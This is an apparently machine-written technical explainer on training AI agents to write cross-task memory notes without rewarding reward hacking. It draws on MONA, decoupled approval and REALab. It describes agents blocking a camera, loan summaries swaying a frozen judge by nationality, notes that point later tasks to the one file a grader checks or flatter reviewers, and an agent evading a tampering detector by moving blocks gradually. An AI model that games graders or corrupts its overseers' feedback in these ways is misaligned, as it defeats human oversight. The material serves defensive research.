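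The loan experiment also doesn't show how approval would teach an agent to write complete notes. The MONA agents got no reward for including the facts that the second step needed. Lindner told Filan that the applications contained only five to ten relevant facts and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could repeat everything. He expected worse results with a long document and a short summary, which is the usual situation for a note about a task that took dozens of turns. He thought the obvious fix was to have a rater judge whether the summary seemed to contain all the information relevant to the decision.

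The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box adds 1 to the reward, each move subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can get two boxes in. The team computed the approval for each move from the reward that a policy could expect afterward if it always did the intended thing. Blocking the camera earned no approval because that policy would not have exploited the blocked camera.

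The fully myopic agent pushed in one box. As the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon, agents began to block the camera, at first only from starting positions where this took few moves. Adding random noise to the approval made short-horizon agents less competent, so they needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it hardly changed the horizon at which hacking began. The noise therefore narrowed the range of horizons at which agents did the task without hacking, but did not eliminate it. Lindner recalled that horizons of about 5 to 15 still worked, and that he was surprised by how mild the effect of noise was.

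| Approval in Camera Dropbox | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Pushes in one box | Blocks the camera |
| Noisy | Often fails the task | Blocks the camera, with a narrower safe range in between |
| None | Fails the task | Blocks the camera, but less readily than with very noisy approval |

In another test on the same grid, the team started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This is encouraging for retraining a model that has already learned to write grader notes, although the result may not carry over from a grid with two boxes to a language model.

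These experiments show that keeping later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions can remove a hack that ordinary training finds, but they don't show how often ordinary training finds one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in their post that they worked hard to make the hacking appear and to make it easy to see. They also built an auction game in which two agents could profit by colluding, but the agents never settled on collusion under ordinary training. MONA therefore had nothing to prevent, and the team left the game out of its main results.

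### When approval comes from running the next step

A developer who wants to base approval on evidence instead of opinion could, for instance, let a frozen copy of a model finish the task from where the agent left off. The copy's score then serves as the approval. Training no longer changes the frozen copy, and the agent can't coordinate with its own future self because a different model takes over.

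Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the resulting reward served as the summary's approval. The hack returned, as the agent quickly learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model according to nationality, and changing the nationality on an application again changed the results. The frozen model had no part in any plan, but the agent could still learn what influenced its decisions. In the causal diagram, an arrow now runs from a later state to the approval, which restores the path that MONA was meant to remove.

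Suppose a developer scores each note by giving it to a frozen agent, running B, and comparing the result with a run that had no note. If the frozen agent exploits what it reads as readily as the trained agent would, the useful note earns 0.30 and the grader note 0.45, the same as under full cross-task credit. The approval score therefore rewards a note's effect on B, even though the training code never adds B's reward to A's.

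### Six ways to build an approval score

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe according to how much the score depends on what happens after the action. They left testing the whole range to future work, so the consequences for notes described here are inferences.

In the most restrictive method, the overseer scores a note by how much it would help them if they had to do the next task on the project themselves. An engineer who intends to do the work properly gains little from knowing which file the grader reads, so a note with that information scores near zero. But some notes, such as a reminder that the agent's search tool skips hidden folders, score too low because they would help the agent and not a person.

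In the next method, the overseer predicts how much the action will help, assuming that the agent itself will continue, but doesn't watch it do so. Farquhar and colleagues used this method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. It can reward notes that only the agent needs. The agent can also do better than the overseer could, because judging an idea is easier than inventing it. Lindner told Filan that he often recognizes an excellent research proposal that he would never have thought of. But the overseer now has to predict what the agent would do with the grader note, and might conclude only that the agent would get good scores.

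A third option is to delegate the prediction to someone better informed, such as a research team or a prediction market. Traders betting on B's score would notice that the grader note raises it and would bid the price up. The overseer would see the high price but not the reason for it, and would approve the note. The paper describes the same failure for loan summaries.

The remaining methods test the note on a later task instead of predicting its effect. The overseer could do a practice version of B using the note and reward the note by the resulting score. This blocks any hack that the overseer would never carry out, but a note can lead an honest reader to carry out a hack without knowing it. If the note warns that the slow tests are unreliable and not worth running, a trusting engineer skips them and the flawed code passes. Farquhar and colleagues group the frozen-model failure with this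 method.

Alternatively, the agent itself could do the practice version in a simulator. Its incentives would then be nearly the same as in ordinary training, except that it would gain nothing from exploiting features the simulator lacks. If the practice version of B uses the real grader, the grader note earns the highest reward. Finally, the overseer could wait for the real B and use the reward from B as the approval, which is cross-task credit with $g = 1$.

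The safest rule is to let the overseer predict what a reader will do with a note, but not to score the note by having a reader act on it. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude scores that someone has reverse-engineered from outcomes. This means a developer can't collect thousands of old notes along with the rewards that followed them, train a model to predict reward from the text, and use that model as the approver. The model would never see what happens after a new note, but it would have learned from past outcomes that notes about graders lead to high reward.

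The rule can have one small exception. In the discussion under the post, Shah recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, because this seems safe and catches careless mistakes. For a memory write, the immediate result is the state of the memory after the change, so the overseer can see whether the agent saved the note under the wrong name or overwrote an older one.

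### Learned approval in a 2026 extension

Human overseers can't read every note an agent writes during training, so in practice a model would have to do most of the approving. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took a first look at approval from trained models. Heath repackaged the public code and confirmed the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA from the MONA team's released result files. This was not an independent replication of the training. After ordinary training, agents blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. After MONA with ideal approval, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 percent.

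Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One small classifier estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best of these runs, the agent did not hack, but it did the intended thing only 11.9 percent of the time.

| Training in Camera Dropbox | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
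|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released results | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row doesn't show whether learned approval works. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of Heath's configurations used a single random seed. Heath points out that an agent that mostly fails at the task has little chance to hack it, so the zero may be due to weak training rather than safe training. With more steps, the agent might have become competent or started blocking the camera.

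The design also requires someone to label examples of hacking so that the classifier can learn to recognize it. A developer who can reliably label grader notes could penalize them directly, but MONA is appealing mainly because it should also work on hacks that nobody has spotted.

### The two notes under approval

In the running example, writing either note lowers A's reward by 0.02. Suppose the overseer gives the useful note an approval of 0.10 and the grader note 0, since the grader note doesn't help anyone do the work. The net credit is then $-0.02 + 0.10 = 0.08$ for the useful note and $-0.02$ for the grader note. Training now encourages the useful note and discourages the grader note, which no choice of the discount $g$ could achieve in this example.

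However, the agent also controls the note's wording. It might call the one file that the grader checks "the project's core tests" and advise its reader to focus there. If this wording gets an approval of 0.12, the grader note nets 0.10 and scores highest.

| What the agent writes during A | Change in A's reward | Approval | Net credit | Approval if the grader note is well worded | Net credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
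| No note | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful note | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.08 | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| Grader note | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.12 | +0.10 |

This is single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA doesn't prevent it. They argue that it is the easier problem, since an overseer has fewer places to look for a trick in one step than in a long chain of steps. Training favours whichever note reads best to the overseer, because B's reward of 0.95 has no effect on the credit. The grader note therefore gets no advantage from being a hack, and a polished but useless note could win just as easily.

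Random errors in approval do much less damage than consistent ones. If the overseer's scores for the useful note and the grader note average 0.10 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the grader note scores higher in about 8 percent of comparisons. Over many comparisons those errors cancel, and the useful note is still favored. If the overseer consistently overrates confident wording, that error doesn't cancel, and training will push the agent toward such wording. Lindner made a similar point to Filan, calling random noise a fairly benign model of human error and systematic bias potentially more of a problem.

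A more perceptive overseer does not always make training safer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with ideal approval, MONA finds the best possible policy for the environment's reward. This is reassuring about capability, but when the reward is flawed, the best policy for it includes the hack. An overseer who predicted B's measured reward perfectly would give the two notes approval scores of 0.30 and 0.45, and the grader note would win by the same margin as under full cross-task credit.

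In the interview, Filan pointed out that the problem arises when an overseer foresees that an action will lead to high reward but misses the bad way it comes about. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward is safe, because the action earns nothing extra, and so is one who sees both the reward and how it comes about. Lindner thought the problem case unlikely for a person imagining the future step by step, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan's example was an agent that hands its goal to another optimizer whose methods the overseer can't trace. In a memory directory, the equivalent might be a note that tells its reader to run a saved script before submitting any work. An approver can correctly predict that the script will make the checks pass without knowing whether it fixes the code or disables the checks.

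If the approval is below 0.02, it doesn't make up for the reward lost by writing, and training still discourages notes. If it is very large, the agent will neglect A to write more notes. In the test-writing environment, the team weighted the reward for the tests at a tenth of the reward for the code. Approval should also measure how much better the note is than no note, so that a useless note earns zero. Otherwise the agent will learn to leave a note after every task, whether or not it has learned anything worth saving.

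### A procedure for scoring notes

No published experiment trains cross-task notes on approval alone. The following procedure applies the constraints from the MONA work to the running example.

1. The approver scores the note at the end of A and records the score before B starts. Nobody revises it afterwards.
2. The approver sees the description of A, the record of the agent's work on it, the memory before and after the change, and a general description of the tasks likely to come next. The last of these might be "bug fixes in the same repository".
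3. The approver doesn't see B, its reward, any trial run that used the note, or statistics on how earlier notes with similar wording turned out.
4. The approver reads the note before any explanation that the agent offers for it. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to argue for its action, but they warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.
5. The approver answers a fixed set of questions and converts the answers into a score, with zero for a note that adds nothing.
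6. Training adds this score to the credit of the write tokens and to no others.

This method depends mostly on the questions the approver answers. Does the record of A support every claim in the note? Would someone starting the next task find the information they need, or did the agent leave out something important? This applies Lindner's question about loan summaries to a note. Does each line help with the work itself, or only with passing a check on the work? Can the approver explain why each line is there? One commenter on the team's blog post, considering how to apply MONA to long chains of reasoning, proposed that raters mark down any step they can't follow, even a correct one. Under the same rule, an approver would mark down a note for containing a script of unknown purpose, without having to prove that the script does harm.

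When the agent deletes or rewrites an old note, the approver should see what it removed. An agent can make the memory worse by replacing an accurate note with one that only sounds better, and the approver couldn't tell this from the new text alone.

Step 6 limits the score to the write tokens because the approver reads the record of A. If the approval counted toward every action in A, the agent could get a higher score by arranging its work to make the note look well supported, for example by running only the tests that support it. Step 6 removes that direct reward, but the text of a note can still mislead the approver. Decoupled approval addresses a related problem, in which the agent's action corrupts the approval itself, by training on a query action sampled separately from the one the agent carries out.

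In code, the change is small:

```
for k in 1..K:
    before      = memory
    run[k]      = agent(task[k], memory)
    R[k]        = grade(run[k])
    memory      = run[k].memory_at_end
    approval[k] = approve(task[k], run[k], before, memory)    # fixed before task k+1

for k in 1..K:
    for token in run[k]:
        credit = R[k] + (weight * approval[k] if token.is_write else 0)
        loss  -= (credit - baseline) * token.logprob
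```

`approve` takes the most resources. Lindner guessed that producing the feedback would take more resources than MONA saves by not passing rewards back through time. A person can't check the full record of a long coding task for every note. The same commenter suggested having AI debaters argue over which of two candidate steps is better, then having a human decide and training a model to imitate the human's decisions. Notes suit this arrangement because a developer can sample several from the same finished task and ask which is best, a narrower question than how much each one is worth. An approver can also test a note by having a model answer questions about the task using only the note.

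### When the method's authors would use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They judged that reward hacking was still easy enough to detect and patch, that it could do only limited harm, and that MONA would probably reduce performance somewhat. They recommended improving monitoring first. Shah gave the same advice in the discussion of the post, saying there was little serious reward hacking at the time and hardly any that took several steps.

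They allowed that MONA may be worth using despite its drawbacks, even before systems become far more capable, if a developer cares a great deal about one safety property, can't tolerate even rare hidden violations and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. They compared training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the violations that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. A memory store that agents will read in hundreds of later tasks could be such a case, since one bad note can cause harm many times before anyone finds it.

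By June 2025 Lindner sounded somewhat more open to using MONA soon. He told Filan that it might plausibly improve performance in the near term, since MONA agents did better than ordinary ones at the real task in the team's environments. He also said that standard training on human feedback is already close to MONA, because it usually optimizes one response at a time. He most wanted to see a realistic demonstration next, on agents that a developer would want to build.

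## Keeping the agent's notes from corrupting the approval

Training on approval works only if the agent's notes don't distort the approval. An approver usually has to see the memory store, which the agent wrote, for example to tell whether a new note repeats an old one. Suppose the grader note in the running example ends with the line "Reviewers have found notes like this very reliable." A language model that reads this line while scoring notes may score them more generously. Those scores train the agent, so it can learn to write such lines. MONA leaves this incentive in place because it doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking.

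Language-model judges respond to surrounding text. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which judges rated the same answer differently once they could see context from the agent's peers, and the direction of the shift could vary by judge.

### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the tampering problem. An agent tampers when it interferes with the process for telling it what to pursue, for example by writing a line in a note that is aimed at the approver. The paper distinguishes tampering from reward gaming, in which the feedback arrives intact but describes the task badly, as when an agent in task B satisfies the one test file the grader checks.

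The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, can't represent tampering because it assumes that the agent always receives the true reward. Kumar and colleagues drop that assumption in the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. At each step, the agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$ and also submits a query $q$. A feedback provider answers the query with $\delta(s, q)$. Meanwhile the action moves the world to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives

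$$\tilde{d} = c(s', q, \delta(s, q))$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. The action affects the score because $c$ depends on the state that the action produces. The true reward stays in the model, but only to evaluate the agent and not to train it.

When the feedback is approval, the query $q$ is a possible action, and $\delta(s, q)$ measures how much the overseer approves of taking it. For memory writing, $s$ is the record of task A and the store before the agent saves its note, $a$ is the note it saves, $s'$ is the store with that note added, and $q$ is the note the approver scores.

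No algorithm can learn under every kind of corruption. If the agent's action overwrites every score with the same constant, for example, the scores carry no information. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, therefore assume that corruption is additive and independent of the query:

$$c(s', q, d) = d + c_{s'}$$

Each state $s$ adds a fixed amount $c_s$ to every score, regardless of the action being scored. Even this mild corruption breaks ordinary approval training, in which the agent asks about the action it takes, so $q = a$. The agent then maximizes $\delta(s, a) + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'} \mid s, a]$, and it will tamper whenever tampering gives a higher total than behaving well.

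### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval trains the agent on approval of an action other than the one it carried out. The policy-gradient version, DA-PG, repeats four lines:

```
observe state s
draw action a from policy(s); separately draw query q from policy(s)
carry out a; receive next state s2 and score d = c(s2, q, delta(s, q))
theta = theta + step_size * d * gradient of log policy(q | s)
```

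In the second line, the query and the action are drawn independently from the same policy. In the third, the action changes the world and may corrupt the feedback, but the overseer judges the query. The fourth line is the ordinary policy-gradient update, except that it changes the probability of the query rather than the action. Setting $q = a$ in the second line gives ordinary approval training.

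The proof that additive corruption cancels takes two steps. The expected update splits into a part for the true approval and a part for the corruption:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,q) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid s)\right]$$

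The last term is a product of two separate averages only because $c_{s'}$ depends on the action, the gradient depends on the query, and the two draws are independent. The second of those averages is zero:

$$\sum_q \pi_\theta(q \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(q \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_q \pi_\theta(q \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

On average, the agent receives the same update it would have received from uncorrupted approval. The corruption adds noise, so a single update can be wrong, but the errors have no consistent direction. The overseer doesn't have to recognize tampering for this to work.

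Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which needs a correction because its running estimates pool scores from different stages of training. Suppose a good action deserves a score of 0.10, while a tampering action deserves 0 but adds 0.5 to whatever score comes back when the agent carries it out. Early in training the agent chooses tampering 80 percent of the time, and later 20 percent. Corruption therefore adds 0.40 to the average score early on and 0.10 later. The good action scores 0.10 higher than tampering in both periods:

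| | Average score early | Average score later | Pooled over 100 queries early and 100 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 0.50 (20 queries) | 0.20 (80 queries) | 0.26 |
| Tampering | 0.40 (80 queries) | 0.10 (20 queries) | 0.34 |

Pooling reverses the order because the agent asks about tampering mostly in the period when it also tampers most. Dividing each update by the probability of the query (importance sampling) gives the two periods equal weight for both actions. The averages then become 0.35 for the good action and 0.25 for tampering.

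Uesato and colleagues found the same effect in a toy problem with two actions. The corrected algorithm favoured the good action on more than 80 percent of steps in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 without the correction and none with ordinary approval. DA-PG doesn't need the correction because it keeps no pooled estimates. But a developer who trained a reward model on approval scores logged throughout training could bring the problem back.

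### The REALab experiments

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test whether agents tamper with their feedback. The agent collects apples and receives all its feedback through registers, which are pairs of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number. The agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one block in a pair distorts the next reading, and moving the other distorts all later readings.

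Uesato and colleagues tested game-playing neural networks in this world. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 but ends the episode. A network that had learned the task from the true rewards supplied the approval, with no deliberate penalty for tampering. The team counted an episode as tampering if any reading differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

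| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, no registers | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning through registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |

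Most of the improvement came from myopic approval alone, without decoupling. The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples, while the approval agents tampered only when collecting apples brought them close to a block. Decoupling then cut the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate from 18 to 6 percent, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain by tampering. The experiment used only two seeds, but tampering rates for these agents differed by less than 3 percentage points between them.

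The researchers also penalized an ordinary agent whenever a trained detector flagged tampering. The agent learned to shift each block a little at a time and escaped detection in 46 percent of episodes. Decoupling made no difference in another apple task, where the approver had been trained to avoid tampering. The policy-gradient agents tampered in 1 percent of episodes with or without it. But across 1,000 small random problems, DA-PG reached at least 80 percent of the approver's return in all of them, and ordinary approval did so in 35 percent.

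No published work appears to have tested decoupled approval on a language model since then. Research on reward tampering has continued with other methods. For example, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) develops current utility optimization, in which an agent judges possible changes to its objective using its current objective.

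The REALab results may understate how much memory writing needs decoupling. In REALab, an agent could collect apples without touching a block, and Kumar and colleagues had to place the blocks close to the apples for agents to discover tampering. But an agent that writes notes puts text in front of the approver every time it does its job.

### One note to store and another to score

Decoupled approval, adapted to memory, has the agent write two notes at the end of task A, sampled separately from the same record of the task. The developer saves one in the store, and the approver scores the other, which is not saved.

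```
run    = agent(task, memory)
stored = write_note(run)             # saved
query  = write_note(run)             # scored, then discarded
memory = memory + stored
score  = approve(task, run, memory, query)

loss -= (R - b1) * logprob(run, stored)
loss -= weight * (score - b2) * logprob(query)
```

The reward $R$ for task A still applies to the stored note, since writing that note took the effort, while the approval applies only to the query. Because both notes come from the same distribution, the two updates together equal, on average, the update from crediting a single note with both the task reward and uncorrupted approval. The agent must also sample the reasoning that leads up to each note separately, because two notes that followed from one plan to flatter the reviewer would not be independent.

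Suppose the agent writes the useful note and the grader note equally often. An uninfluenced approver scores the useful note 0.10 and the grader note 0. Saving the grader note, which includes a line for reviewers, adds 0.5 either to every score or only to the scores of other grader notes.

| Stored note | Scored note | Score if 0.5 goes to every note | Score if 0.5 goes only to grader notes |
|---|---|---|---|
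| Useful | Useful | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Useful | Grader | 0 | 0 |
| Grader | Useful | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Grader | Grader | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average for useful notes | | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Average for grader notes | | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the increase applies to every note, the useful note still leads by 0.10, as it would without corruption. When it applies only to grader notes, the grader note leads by 0.15, so training encourages that note. With ordinary approval, where the approver scores the note the agent saved, the grader note would lead by 0.40 in both cases.

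A developer can make the cancellation exact by saving one note and scoring several others against the same store. Subtracting the group's average then removes any amount that all the scores share. For example, a useful note and a grader note that score 0.60 and 0.50 get advantages of +0.05 and −0.05, the same as if they had scored 0.10 and 0. This fails if the scale has a ceiling. On a scale that stops at 1, notes that deserve 0.7 and 0.6 would both score 1 after a shared increase of 0.5, so they would get the same advantage.

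### Where persistent notes break the assumption

Uesato and colleagues call actions "self-aggrandizing" if they raise the score only for queries about the same action, and they acknowledge that such actions violate their assumption. They suspect that the method could still work if the agent takes these actions rarely enough, and in the example it does. If the agent writes the grader note with probability $p$, the note's average score is $0.5p$, which exceeds the useful note's 0.10 only when $p$ is above 0.2. An agent that starts by writing the grader note 5 percent of the time would therefore learn to stop writing it.

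Persistence removes that protection because a saved note can influence every later scoring. If the agent writes a grader note in 5 percent of tasks and nobody deletes any, the store has about a 23 percent chance of containing at least one after five tasks and a 64 percent chance after twenty. From the fifth task on, scores would favor the grader note when averaged across stores. Per-episode credit doesn't help, since the reward goes to the new grader note and not to the old one that raised its score. A developer could return the store to a clean copy every few tasks or swap stores between separately trained agents. An old note that raises all scores equally does no lasting harm. In REALab, a constant distortion that lasted for a whole episode added noise to approval training but didn't change which actions scored highest.

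An agent can also target particular queries much more easily in text than with blocks. Kumar and colleagues list as a limitation that REALab's registers can't permanently raise the feedback for specific actions only. The low tampering rates are therefore little evidence about notes, where one sentence can recommend a kind of note or cast doubt on its rivals. "Earlier notes about slow tests turned out to be wrong" would lower the score of an honest warning about slow tests. A developer can check for such effects by scoring a fixed set of sample notes with and without the suspect note in the store. Unequal shifts in the scores would show that the corruption depends on the query.

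Sometimes the approver also needs the stored note to judge the query. If the agent saves a useful note and the approver then scores an identical one against the updated store, an honest approver gives it 0 because it adds nothing. As the agent learns to write the useful note every time, approval for that note shrinks toward zero, even without tampering. The approver should therefore judge the query against the store as it was before the agent saved the new note.

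Older notes can also shift scores for good reasons. If an older note correctly records that the team needs the test commands written down, the approver should score a new note higher if it supplies them. The corruption function cannot distinguish this legitimate influence from manipulation.

### Scoring before saving, or hiding the store

An approver who judges the query against the old store doesn't need to see the newly saved note, so a developer can drop the second note and have the approver score the agent's one note before saving it. Uesato and colleagues describe this arrangement, in which a person scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out, as an intuitive but impractical comparison. It would be too slow for an agent that acts many times a minute. But the approver has time to score a note written at the end of a task, because the agent doesn't need it until the next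 task begins.

Scoring a note before saving it prevents the saved note from affecting its own score, even in targeted ways. Decoupling is still useful when the developer can't control the order, for instance when many agents share a store or when the overseers are engineers who read the notes as part of their work.

| Source of influence on the score | Two independent notes | Scoring before saving | Hiding the store as well |
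|---|---|---|---|
| New note raises every score | Cancels on average | Blocked | Blocked |
| New note raises scores for its own kind | Remains | Blocked | Blocked |
| Older notes raise every score | Cancels on average | Cancels on average | Blocked |
| Older notes raise scores for one kind | Remains | Remains | Blocked |
| Wording of the note under review | Remains | Remains | Remains |

None of these methods fixes an approver that misjudges a note. The proof for decoupled approval assumes that approval is accurate, and a stronger approver may not be accurate enough. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with fixed weights that save past attempts along with a language model's grade for each one. Wrong attempts received inflated grades. More capable models regraded the attempts more accurately, but their errors still tended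 to match those of the original grader.

The study also gives a reason to keep approval scores out of the store. Asadolahi and colleagues prove that if an agent trusts high-graded attempts more, an inflated grade increases a wrong attempt's influence, even when the agent retrieves old attempts by similarity alone. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, their agent answered 52.4 percent of questions correctly without memory, 54.0 percent with its own grades and 56.9 percent after a correction for inflated grades.

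An approver that keeps its own memory could likewise carry a mistake from one scoring to the next. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of agentic language-model judges, mentions an earlier system whose memory seemed to have limited benefit and might have spread errors. Starting the approver with no memory of earlier scorings for each note avoids this.

Hiding the memory store from the approver prevents older notes from influencing the approval, but the developer would also have to cut any notes the agent read during task A from the record of that task. The approver then can't compare the new note with the old ones.

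In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), a judge scores answers to memory questions without seeing the agent's memory or the evidence the agent retrieved. It can do this because it has the correct answers for comparison. An approver, however, has no correct answer to compare a new note with.

Hiding context from a judge can make its feedback harmful. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had language models revise their answers using a judge's report. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit constraints, the answers met 84 percent of constraints before revision, 70 percent after revision if the judge hadn't seen the instruction, and 88 percent if it had. The hidden text was an instruction, not a memory store, so the size of the loss may differ for memory. Showing the judge a random 63 percent of the constraints recovered most of the benefit, which suggests that an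 approver might manage with a partial view. For example, a developer could show it only the older notes that a person has checked, along with a list of the files the new note would change.

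## Scoring notes with immediate tests instead of later tasks

Wording can make a poor note look good to an approver, even one that cannot see the memory store. A developer can reduce that influence by testing what the note contains. For example, a model that has never seen the record of task A could be given only the agent's note and asked to name the command that runs the tests. It can answer from the useful note but not from the grader note, however well the agent worded it. A test like this is immediate if it produces a score soon after the agent writes the note, without running the later tasks.

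Several groups that train memory agents have built immediate tests for notes. They wanted a clearer signal than one score at the end of a long job, and none of them was trying to avoid rewarding effects on later tasks. Most also include the final score in the reward, so a developer who wants to use only the immediate tests has to remove it.

### Quizzes, reconstruction, information gain and rubrics

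A quiz is a set of questions with known answers. Researchers often score the replies with F1, which combines the share of the reply's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that are in the reply. If the correct answer is "pytest tests/core" and the model replies "run pytest tests/core", two of the reply's three words are correct and it contains both words of the answer, so F1 is 0.8.

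In a reconstruction test, the training code hides part of what the agent saw, such as a number or a file name, and a model has to fill the gap using the note. This doesn't require a question writer. A prediction loss works the same way, except that the model has to predict what comes next.

Information gain measures how much a note raises a model's probability of giving the right answer. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, define it as

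$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\log P(y^* \mid x, M) - \frac{1}{|y^*|}\log P(y^* \mid x, \varnothing)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^*$ is the correct answer, $|y^*|$ is its length in tokens, $M$ is the memory and $\varnothing$ is an empty memory. Suppose a model gives the right test command an average log-probability of −3.0 per token without the note and −0.5 with it. The gain is 2.5. If the model could have guessed the command anyway, the gain is close to zero, so a note that adds nothing earns nothing.

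Information gain is good at distinguishing accurate text from fluent text that gets the facts wrong. Han and colleagues took questions from a reading-comprehension dataset and paired each with three passages, the real one and two forgeries that kept its style but changed the key facts. They scored each measure by how high it ranked the real passage, with 1 meaning it always ranked that passage first. Random ranking would score about 0.61. Information gain scored 0.977, while three measures of textual similarity scored between 0.71 and 0.73.

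A judge can score notes on the qualities named in a rubric instead of using an answer key. *TrustMem* (2026), for example, uses a verifier that rates each change to the memory for coverage, preservation and faithfulness, then ranks several candidate changes that start from the same memory state.

### Rerunning one session from the same memory

*Memory-R2* (May 2026) contains the clearest example of testing notes with a quiz right after they are written. It trains a 7-billion-parameter model to keep a store of facts about two people who talk over many sessions. The model has two roles, each with its own prompt. As fact extractor, it reads a chunk of conversation and writes short facts, each tagged with the line of dialogue it came from. As memory manager, it compares each new fact with similar entries in the store, then inserts the fact, updates an entry, deletes one or does nothing. A separate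 model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, answers questions from the store and stays fixed during training.

The questions come from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations that marks where the evidence for each answer lies. Let $Q_t$ be the questions whose evidence lies in session $t$. A memory store $M$ then earns

$$R(M, Q_t, t) = \frac{1}{|Q_t|}\sum_{(q,\,a^*) \in Q_t} \text{F1}(\hat{a}, a^*) - \lambda\,\text{Comp}(M, t)$$

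where $\hat{a}$ is the answering model's reply to question $q$ and $a^*$ is the correct answer. The second term penalizes a store that outgrows its budget, a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of all the conversation so far:

$$\text{Comp}(M, t) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{Tok}(M) - \alpha \sum_{s \le t} \text{Tok}(S_s)}{\sum_{s \le t} \text{Tok}(S_s)}\right)$$

Here $\text{Tok}$ counts tokens and $S_s$ is the text of session $s$. Without this penalty, the model could pass any quiz by copying down the whole conversation. Of the four values of $\lambda$ the researchers tried, 0.3 gave the best answers.

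Training applies the reward in two ways. The global branch runs the model through all $T$ sessions 16 times and scores the final memory of each run:

$$r^{G}_{t,i} = R\left(M_T^{(i)}, Q_t, T\right)$$

Run $i$'s actions in session $t$ get credit based on how this score compares with the other runs' scores. A fact noted in session 3 therefore earns credit only if the model still has it at the end.

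The local branch picks about half of the sessions at random. For each one, it restores the memory that one run had just before the session, reruns only that session four times and scores each result at once:

$$r^{L}_{t,j} = R\left(M_t^{(i_0,\,j)}, Q_t, t\right)$$

The index $i_0$ marks the run that supplied the starting memory, and $j$ counts the reruns. All four reruns start from that same memory, so apart from noise in the answering, any difference in score must come from what the model did in session $t$. The two branches use the same questions and reward formula and differ mainly in when the quiz takes place. Only the global score depends on what the model does after session $t$.

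```
for i in 1..16:
    run all sessions; save the memory before each one
for t in a random half of the sessions:
    start = saved memory before session t, from one run
    for j in 1..4:
        M = rerun session t from start
        local_score[t][j] = R(M, Q[t], t)       # no later session has run
for i in 1..16, for t in 1..T:
    global_score[t][i] = R(final memory of run i, Q[t], T)
```

The developers also lengthened the runs in stages, from 8 sessions to 16 and then 32. They trained on only two conversations, with 328 questions between them, and tested on seven others.

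| Training | F1 | Needed evidence missing from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches, with the 8-16-32 schedule | 49.67 | 6.7% |
| Global branch only, with the schedule | 46.62 | 10.2% |
| Both branches, with 32 sessions from the start | 24.12 | 46.5% |

The local branch added about 3 points, which is probably more than noise, since the full method's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.60 over three runs. The schedule mattered far more. Without it, the model trained on long stretches before it could handle short ones, and validation F1 rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.27 because early mistakes stayed in the memory and spoiled later sessions.

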